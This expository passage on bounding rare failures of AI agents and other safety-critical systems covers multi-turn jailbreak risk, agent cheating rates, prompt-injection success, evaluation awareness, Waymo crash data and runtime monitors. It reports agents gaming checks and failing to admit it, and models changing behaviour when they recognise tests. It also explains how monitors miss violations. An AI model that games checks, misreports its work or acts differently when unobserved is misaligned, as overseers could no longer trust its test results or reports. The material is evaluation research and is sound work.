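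Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of failure. They compared their method with two others that train a sampler to favour the rare event, as in importance sampling. They first used each method to search for highly toxic stories, then reused the same samples with a lower toxicity threshold. The true rate under the new definition was about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The trained samplers' estimates were less than half of that, because the samplers had concentrated on highly toxic stories and seldom produced milder ones. The estimates from Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2% of the true rate when it used the activations early on, and within 14% when it used toxicity alone.

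## Tests of language models over conversations and agent runs

Those experiments scored text that a model wrote in one go. Most people use language models in conversations or as agents, which act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Judging a single reply is close to checking a state property, because the verdict depends only on that message. A conversation or an agent's run is a trajectory, and its state includes the user's messages and everything the tools have returned or changed.

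### A rule that no single action breaks

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices under the rule "no payment before approval". Here are two runs:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the invoice | Agent reads the invoice |
| 2 | Agent asks the manager for approval | Agent asks the manager for approval |
| 3 | Manager approves | Agent pays |
| 4 | Agent pays | Manager approves |

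Run B breaks the rule at step 3, but a check that looks at each event separately gives the same result for both runs because they contain the same four events. For one invoice, the monitor automaton needs three states: waiting, approved and error. If several invoices are open at once, it needs a separate record for each, or the approval of one would seem to apply to all of them.

A conversation can break a rule even when each reply is acceptable on its own. Suppose a tutoring assistant may give hints but not the full solution to a graded assignment. If it reveals one line of a twenty-line solution per reply, each reply is an acceptable hint, but together the replies give the student the full solution. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation and notes that most safety filters still evaluate each exchange separately.

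Other rules, such as "no reply contains dangerous instructions", apply the same test to every reply. This is an "always p" property, like the pump's dose limit. A tester can judge each reply separately but has to run the whole conversation, because the model's later replies depend on the earlier ones.

### Bounding the risk of a whole conversation

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model gives at least one catastrophic reply in a conversation. They call this risk a temporal property. Because a conversation can go in countless ways, the probability is defined only once someone specifies how the user's questions are chosen.

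The team started from 68 harmful goals in a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but milder questions. The team then used four random processes to pick five of these questions for each conversation. One picked questions at random and sometimes added text meant to get past refusals. Two followed chains of similar questions, and one of these had to end close to the harmful goal. The fourth chose the next question based on whether the model being tested had refused the last one.

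For each goal and each process, the team sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median bounds for chains that end close to the goal. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
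| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5% to 24.3% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% to 45.7% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% to 50.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2% to 71.8% | 53.3% to 80.5% |

Fifty conversations can be enough to show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. One catastrophic conversation out of 50 gives an interval of 0.1% to 10.6% for the catastrophe rate, and even with none, the upper bound is 7.1%. Each model also has 272 intervals, one for each goal and process, so at a 95% confidence level as many as 14 could miss the true value.

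The intervals are also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct, but the judge's errors accumulate over a conversation just as failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag about 5% of harmless five-turn conversations and 39% of those with 50 turns, so a judge that is accurate enough for single replies may be useless for long conversations.

### Five chances or a different response

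Wang and colleagues compared their results with two simpler tests. In one, they put each of the 100 questions to the model separately. In the other, they grouped the questions into fixed conversations of five. They then counted how often the lower bound from the random conversations exceeded the failure rate in the simpler test by more than five percentage points. For cybercrime, there are 160 combinations of goal and process:

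| Model | Lower bound well above the single-question rate | Lower bound well above the rate for fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 110 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | 16 |

Tests that use single questions clearly understate the risk of a conversation. Some of this gap arises simply because a five-question conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If each question had a 10% chance of a catastrophic reply, independently of the others, 41% of conversations would contain at least one. Most of the gap disappears when the simpler test also has five turns.

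Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how a model responds to a question. Wang and colleagues give examples in which a model refused a question when it was asked alone but answered it in the middle of a conversation. A tester could measure this effect as the amount by which the rate for real conversations exceeds the rate that five independent questions would produce.

For one randomly chosen goal, the team also varied the number of questions from one to nine. The bounds generally rose with more questions for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. They changed little for gpt-oss, and for Mistral they were already very high with a single question.

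Testers still need to generate long conversations even if they bound the failure rate at each turn and combine the bounds. *TRACE* (2026) gives the union bound for this case, in which the failure rate at each turn is an average over the histories that the model itself produces up to that turn. Estimating the rate at turn 10 therefore requires conversations that have already lasted nine turns.

Another option is a worst-case bound that holds for any history, but such bounds fall quickly when multiplied. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 90% whatever came before, the lower bound on the probability that ten replies are all safe is about 35%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each group and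 of moving safely between groups, so the worst group's bound doesn't have to be applied to a conversation that never enters that group. The resulting bound is about twice the simple one. In tests on six models, the observed safety was higher than the bound.

### Testing a long run in pieces

Developers sometimes want to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous multi-step task. Because complete successes are rare, they divide the task into milestones and test whether the agent can reach each one from a prepared starting state. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with a four-milestone task, and two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

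Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what 40 such failures imply about an agent that can keep trying. If the chance of success is the same at every milestone, it is below 8.8% with 97.5% confidence, because at 8.8% all 40 attempts would fail only 2.5% of the time. The next step depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails:

| After a failed attempt, the agent | Attempts allowed before the chance of completing the task could exceed 1% |
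|---|---|
| starts again from the beginning | at least 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, an agent that has to start over after a failure has about a 0.006% chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs in any given sequence of four attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, which it gets within ten attempts about 0.8% of the time and within eleven about 1.2% of the time. The same test record therefore supports very different claims depending on whether the agent keeps its progress, and an agent that can save files or notes is closer to one that does.

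Multiplying the milestones' probabilities also requires each tested rate to remain an upper limit whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose that in 5% of cases the agent finds an approach that works for every milestone, and in all other cases it fails at every one. Testing two milestones separately would give a success rate of 5% for each, and multiplying these would suggest a rate of 0.25% for both together, when the true rate is 5%.

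The starting states are another weakness because people construct them, whereas importance splitting restarts runs from states that earlier runs reached. An agent that gets to a milestone by itself may have useful files or knowledge that the prepared state lacks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone tests can't check whether the prepared states represent those an agent would reach by itself. They also cite earlier work that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

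### From a thousand queries to half a million

A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries and then release it to receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to narrow this gap by getting more information from each query. They estimate the probability that the model answers the query badly, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording whether one answer was bad. This probability can be tiny but is rarely zero.

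A few queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and most of the risk often comes from them. The method forecasts how high the worst will be in a larger set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
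4. Extend the line to smaller shares. The score at a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the line predicts that it will keep shrinking by a third:

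| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The lower rate is an advantage for safety because a forecast that is too low makes the model seem safer than it is.

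The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

The team also forecast the probability of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. In these experiments, the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a bad answer. In another experiment, the team varied the instructions that tell a model its job and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of five percentage points.

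These forecasts assume that queries the developer hasn't seen come from the same distribution as the test queries, although real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. They also assume that the tail continues along the line set by the ten highest scores. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a different and much more dangerous kind. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain none of them 98% of the time, and in those cases the developer couldn't detect them from the ten highest scores.

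Applying the method to trajectories would be harder. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular bad answer directly from the model's token probabilities. This isn't possible for a conversation or an agent's run, because other people and tools contribute to it. A tester would instead have to repeat each one many times, or millions of times to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples, but only for single questions. The paper notes that conversations would also require a model of how users respond to the answers.

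### Longer tasks and the hazard

The best-known data on how failure grows with length are about whether agents complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. An agent has a one-hour horizon if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ord interpreted the horizon as a half-life, which assumes a constant hazard, or failure rate per unit of task length. This assumption is natural if a task is a chain of steps and each step can end the attempt. The agent should then complete about 80% of tasks one third as long as its horizon.

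Ord later abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard, and Zhao used repeated runs to test it. If every task has its own constant hazard, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which that horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

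If the hazard fell during a task, the factor would be four or more. The lower figure suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on, or that a task's difficulty depends only loosely on how long people need for it. It could also be an artefact, because runs launched together may fail together, for example during a server problem, which makes repeated success look easier than it is. Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths, but METR's data don't include such observations.

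METR reports that model capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A time horizon measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, not how often they break safety rules. An agent can complete its task by paying an invoice without the required approval, or keep the rule by giving up, so a longer horizon could go with more violations or fewer. However, people give longer tasks to agents with longer horizons, and those tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong. If an agent broke a rule with a constant probability of 0.1% per hour of human work, it would do so in 0.1% of one-hour tasks and about 3% of 30-hour tasks.

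A tester can measure the hazard more directly for safety violations than for task failure, because a violation happens at an identifiable step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the hazard of a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode. The same method works for the first violation of a rule. If 900 runs reach step 12 without a violation and nine of them break the rule at that step, the hazard at step 12 is 1%. The study follows episodes of up to 20 steps, and its statistical model estimates a separate baseline for each step, which avoids assuming that the hazard rises or falls.

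Pooling scenarios that differ in how strongly they elicit unsafe actions can still make the hazard appear to fall, as pooling easy and hard tasks does. The hazard can also rise during a run. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that an agent's actions can lead to states where further risky actions are more likely. Under that hypothesis, a 20-step test would underestimate the risk at step 200.

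### What a rate per run implies

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published test results on how often agents cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

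These are trajectory failure rates, but a user's exposure depends on the number of runs. If runs are independent and each has the same probability of cheating, the chance of at least one case is as follows:

| Rate per run | In 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| 62.8% | above 99.9% | practically certain |

The best model in the test would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day.

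The 55% figure depends heavily on the runs being independent. An average rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats 0.8% of the time in each, or 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose 100 runs are drawn at random from all 25 scenarios still has a 55% chance of seeing the model cheat. But a user who repeats one scenario 100 times will almost certainly see it cheat if that scenario is the one where it cheats, and never will otherwise, so the chance for such users averages 4% across the scenarios. Without any assumption about dependence, an average rate of 0.8% implies only that the chance of seeing the model cheat in 100 runs is between 0.8% and 80%.

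The choice of scenarios matters just as much. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a similar test run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is more than twice its rate in Gray Swan's test, and over ten independent runs it would raise the chance of at least one case of cheating from 34% to 69%. Each rate describes a particular set of situations, so the two don't conflict. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would make the 0.8% more precise but no more relevant to other work. Even if Gray Swan had drawn its scenarios at random from real work, it would have had a 7% chance of missing a given kind of situation that makes up a tenth of that work.

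Reports that a model cheated at least once are even harder to interpret. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each in July 2026, and all five cheated. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 475 independent runs, so this result alone can't distinguish it from a model that cheats in most runs. More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, which is another reason to keep success rates separate from violation rates.

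AISI used a language model to look for cheating in single actions and in whole trajectories, then checked this detector against examples people had found by hand. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the detector may have missed some cases. If a detector catches 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8% means a true rate of 1%.

Gray Swan measured how often prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, succeeds within a set number of attacks. Within 15 attacks, the least vulnerable model, Gemini 4 Argon, was compromised in 2.3% of cases, and the most vulnerable, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 94.3%. If attacks were independent and equally effective, 2.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to 0.16% per attack and 21% within 150. But attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure for 150 attacks could be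 higher.

### Tested runs and deployed runs

Every bound so far applies to the distribution of trajectories that the tester sampled. Some differences between that distribution and real use are easy to correct for. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of coding tasks and 5% of browser tasks. If the test is 90% coding tasks and 10% browser tasks, the overall rate is 0.59%. For a company that uses the agent equally for both, the rate is 2.55%. If the developer reports a separate rate for each kind of task, customers can calculate the average for their own mix. However, each rate then needs its own sample, and a bound of 1% requires 299 runs without a violation.

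This correction doesn't work for situations that the test lacks. A new payment tool may report approvals in a different format, or an impatient user may tell the agent three times to hurry. Both change the environment, which is part of the state, and the agent's later actions may change with it. A five-turn test also gives no direct evidence about the agent's behavior at turn 50.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons for real work than the benchmarks suggest. Both critics are concerned with task success, but tasks that allow recovery from mistakes are a particular problem for safety, because an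 agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often restore it and still pass.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes scenarios in which its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and Anthropic calls the current ways of measuring this imperfect. A change in behaviour could also be hard to notice once a model is in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found in pre-release tests that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

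A model's suspicion that it is being tested invalidates a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model breaks the payment rule in 0.1% of the runs that it takes for tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises every test, it has a 74% chance of passing 299 test runs without a violation, in which case the tester will report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That result is correct for test runs, but the rate in use is still 5%. More test runs would only make the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise.

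Long trajectories probably make this problem worse, because a single question contains few clues about where it comes from, while a simulated company has to be convincing in every email, file and error message the agent might look at. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. This should bring the tested distribution closer to the deployed one, but it can't show how large the remaining difference is.

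## Evidence from systems in use

A system in use produces the trajectories that matter, so there is no question of whether a test resembles real use. If the system has run for N hours without a failure, the zero-failure bound gives a failure rate below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence. How useful this bound is depends on how rare failures have to be and whether anyone would have noticed one.

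### A million years of testing

A common requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. This is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system may be one of many on each plane.

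Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a requirement of this kind. If a system has a constant failure rate and a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails.

| Copies under test | Average time until the first failure |
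|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours.

Most of that time comes from the length of each flight. A flight computer that handles ten inputs per second takes 360,000 steps in ten hours, so each step may fail with a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli also considered slower systems, assuming that a test of one input takes a tenth of a second. With one input per hour, a flight has only ten steps, and the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 32. The number of flights is a billion in both cases. (They consider the 32 years optimistic, since slower systems usually do more computing per input.)

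Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't help enough. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

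t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This estimate gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. A 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours requires a billion hours without failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate reliability at these levels.

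Both 1993 papers are about conventional software, but their calculations use only passes and failures, so they also apply to neural networks. One way to reduce the testing needed is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs.

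### What 271 million miles can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, starts from an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

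Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has almost covered the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from the published reductions:

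| Crashes with | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

If the human figures are right, the first reduction is between 79% and 85% and the second is between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance. Both claims are therefore well supported for the streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo's record does not yet support a claim about deaths. The company counts them together with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that it doesn't yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes. The average human rate implies about three deaths over this distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 5% chance of causing none. Showing parity with human drivers takes 275 million miles if there are no deaths, 435 million if there is one, and 578 million if there are two. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the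 last quarter, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

There is some independent confirmation for less serious crashes. In a study of about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The researchers read crash reports and judged which crashes a person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 qualified, so the result depends a good deal on that judgement.

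The comparison also excludes freeways, so the national fatality rate isn't quite the right benchmark either. Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it omits a crash where a Waymo brakes oddly and two cars behind it hit each other.

Crash statistics miss some temporal failures. A car can stand still for one second harmlessly, but standing in a junction for twenty minutes is a problem that won't appear in crash records. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism from safety researcher Phil Koopman that summary figures can play down unusual cases and traffic jams.

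### Updates, conditions and copies

The bounds assume independent draws from one unchanging system. A fleet's record violates this assumption in several ways, most obviously because the software changes. Suppose a robotaxi company updates its software every two months and drives 50 million miles per quarter. The current version will have driven at most 33 million miles. If no one has died in those miles, we can conclude only that this version causes fewer than nine deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human average.

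Most updates change little, so the miles driven before an update are still useful evidence. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out from the record except by running the new version for a long time. How much weight to give the older miles is therefore a judgement about the update.

Operating conditions also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only relative to an environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. A robotaxi's record in Phoenix is little evidence of how safely it would drive in snow. The rules for counting failures can change as well. Waymo (2025) notes that federal crash-reporting rules changed in June 2025, partway through its record.

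Running many copies of a system collects operating hours quickly, but the copies have the same faults and often operate in the same conditions. If a storm causes one car to make an error, it may do the same to the 500 others driving in it. A year without such a storm provides no evidence about how the cars would handle one, however many were on the road.

Running many copies is an even poorer substitute for long runs. If 1,000 pumps each run for a week, the hospital has 1,000 pump-weeks of records, but none from any pump's second week. If a number in the controller's hidden vector drifts for ten days before causing a double dose, the records won't include that double dose. The bound in hours assumes a constant hazard, and this kind of fault violates that assumption.

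### Violations that nobody notices

Collecting enough runs is less of a problem for language models. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches three billion in a month, which is enough to bound the violation rate at 10⁻⁹ per conversation if the conversations are independent and none contains a violation. But nobody can read that many conversations. If people or programs catch only a fraction s of all violations, then n runs with no detected violations bound the failure rate at about 3/(sn). For 299 runs and a detection rate of 10%, the bound is 10%, compared with 1% if every violation were caught. And s is usually unknown, because estimating it requires another, better way of finding violations.

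Violations of temporal rules can be especially hard to notice. Suppose an agent receives a message from a website that it may not book appointments, and then books one through the contact form. A program that checks single actions would miss the violation, because filling in a contact form is an ordinary action that breaks a rule here only because of the earlier refusal.

Now suppose the owner of the website complains two months later. One complaint isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, which would also require the number of runs in which the agent could have done something similar and the share of violations that people report. The complaint is better evidence of how long a violation can take to be detected. If that can take two months, a model that has been in use for six weeks may have no reported violations, however it behaves.

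A poorly monitored model may still pose little risk of catastrophe because it isn't capable of causing one, even if its monitors miss most violations. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and a clean record from weak monitoring can't replace it.

### Adding other evidence to a clean record

Butler and Finelli treat a system as a black box, but engineers usually know more about it than its record shows. They may have proved part of the design correct or built similar systems. *Conservative Bayesian methods* combine this knowledge with the record while assuming as little as possible about everything else.

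Suppose the engineers can justify 90% confidence that a controller has no fault that could cause a violation. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes whatever failure rate makes the conclusion worst. A high rate would probably have led to a failure already, and a very low one hardly matters for the future, so the worst case lies in between. Here it is a rate at which the controller had a 49% chance of getting through the record without a failure. The chance that it fails during an equally long period in future is then at most

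(0.1 × 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) = 2.6%.

| Confidence that there is no fault | Highest chance of failure without a record | After a clean record as long as the future period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion gives 50% for the same situation. The clean record cuts the risk by a factor of three or four in each row, so most of the confidence in the lower rows comes from the prior evidence.

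That evidence is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development process that has produced n successful systems out of n. Starting from ignorance, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a 90% chance requires eight successes. They think even this is optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. For a language model that samples its tokens, a failure rate of exactly zero is rarely credible, so the prior would have to be that the rate is very low.

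A second approach is to count near misses or minor failures, which are more common than serious ones. If one crash in 20 causes a serious injury, we can expect about ten serious injuries in 200 crashes. But the ratio can differ between systems. In the Waymo comparison, about 5.7% of human drivers' injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's. At the human rate, about ten of Waymo's 185 injury crashes would have been serious or fatal, but about three were.

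Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. In its figures up to the end of 2025, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 44% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Applying the human ratio of serious to minor crashes therefore overestimated Waymo's serious crashes. The same method would underestimate serious failures in a system whose minor failures are rare and whose serious ones have other causes.

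Developers can also release a system in stages, to a few users first and then to more, which limits the damage from a fault. But a clean stage doesn't provide much assurance about a much larger one. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% bound allows for about 30 failures in the next 10,000. Doubling the total at each stage is slower but safer, since the same bound allows for at most about three failures in the next 1,000 runs. Each stage must also last longer than violations take to surface. If they take two months, a weekly expansion would reach eight more groups of users before anyone learned of a problem in the first.

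### Following the run that happens

Statistical verification infers something about trajectories that nobody has seen. Runtime monitoring is easier because it follows only the trajectory that is taking place. For the pump's spacing rule, the monitor is an eight-state automaton that does one table look-up per step. It doesn't use a sample size, ε or δ. If its inputs are correct, its verdict on the run so far is certain, however large the network is.

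A monitor can also prevent violations if it checks each action before it takes effect. When the counter is above zero and the controller orders a dose, the monitor blocks the order. The rule then holds on every trajectory, including those that no tester would have sampled. This works because the pump's own action completes the bad prefix. For a rule such as "every alarm gets a response within ten steps", a monitor can detect that nine steps have passed, but it needs another way to produce a response.

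Similar rules for language models are usually past-time rules, which are conditions on what has happened so far, such as "the agent may pay only if a manager approved at an earlier step". The monitor needs one bit, which switches on when an approval arrives and stays on. If managers can withdraw approval, the rule requires an approval with no withdrawal since, and the bit switches off when a withdrawal arrives. In both cases, the monitor updates the bit once per step instead of searching the whole conversation.

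*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system of this kind called TemporalGuard. It treats a conversation as a trajectory, translates each message into basic true-or-false statements, and checks past-time rules against them. The survey presents runtime checking as a complement to proof for systems that contain a large language model, since verifying such a system as a whole is currently impractical. It also describes runtime methods as the most immediately deployable of those it covers. Some useful rules don't fit this format. For example, "at most 2% false alarms over the last 1,000 messages" requires counting, for which the survey recommends more expressive languages.

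*CaMeLoT* (2026), which uses temporal logic to verify agents before they run, lists several other runtime systems, including Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Agent-C is designed to enforce rules such as "no access to sensitive data before the user has logged in". It translates the rules into logical formulas and prevents the model from generating actions that would break them. In tests on several benchmarks, all runs conformed to the rules, as expected of a method that excludes violations by design. These results do not show whether the rules cover everything that could go wrong.

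### Logs with gaps

A monitor gives a certain verdict only if it sees every relevant step. Real logs have missing entries and imprecise measurements, and then the monitor has to consider trajectories that might have happened. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, do this by sampling:

1. Simulate the system from a random starting point within the range that the log allows.
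2. Keep the simulated trajectory only if it passes through every recorded range at the right time.
3. Check whether it breaks the safety rule. If it does, report it as a counterexample.
4. Stop after K valid trajectories without a violation, and report that the system was probably safe.

They choose K so that the evidence favours the hypothesis that at least 99% of the valid trajectories are safe, over the hypothesis that fewer are, by a factor of 100,000. This takes about 1,146 trajectories, as does the zero-failure bound with ε = 1% and δ = 0.001%.

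The method checked each of its three test cases in under 250 seconds. The cases were a jet engine whose air flow must not fall too low, and two systems with speed limits: a standard oscillator and a car with a neural controller that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. For the jet engine, the check took 17 seconds when the log contained 3% of all steps and 226 seconds when it contained 11%. A fuller log is harder to match by chance, so the share of valid simulations fell from 31% to 2.7%.

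A counterexample from this method is only one of many trajectories that fit the log, so the system may not have followed it, although Ghosh and André treat it as a real execution that shows the system to be unsafe. With less precise measurements, the verdict for the jet engine changed from safe to unsafe. A verdict of "safe" depends on the simulator and on the assumed distribution of starting points and disturbances. All three rules apply the same limit at every step, whereas the verdict on a rule about order could depend on a single missing event.

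### What a monitor cannot supply

According to Kekatos and colleagues, runtime checking typically fails because the recording is incomplete: the monitor evaluates the recorded trace correctly, but the trace omits the system's failure. For example, a payment monitor won't detect a payment that the agent makes through a website the monitor doesn't cover.

Wrong labels cause similar trouble. The pump reports its doses as numbers, but a person or program has to decide whether "fine, go ahead I suppose" counts as approval. Such errors are worse for temporal rules because they stay in the monitor's state. Once a program has misread one message as an approval, the monitor lets every later payment through. In a check on single messages, the same error would affect only that message.

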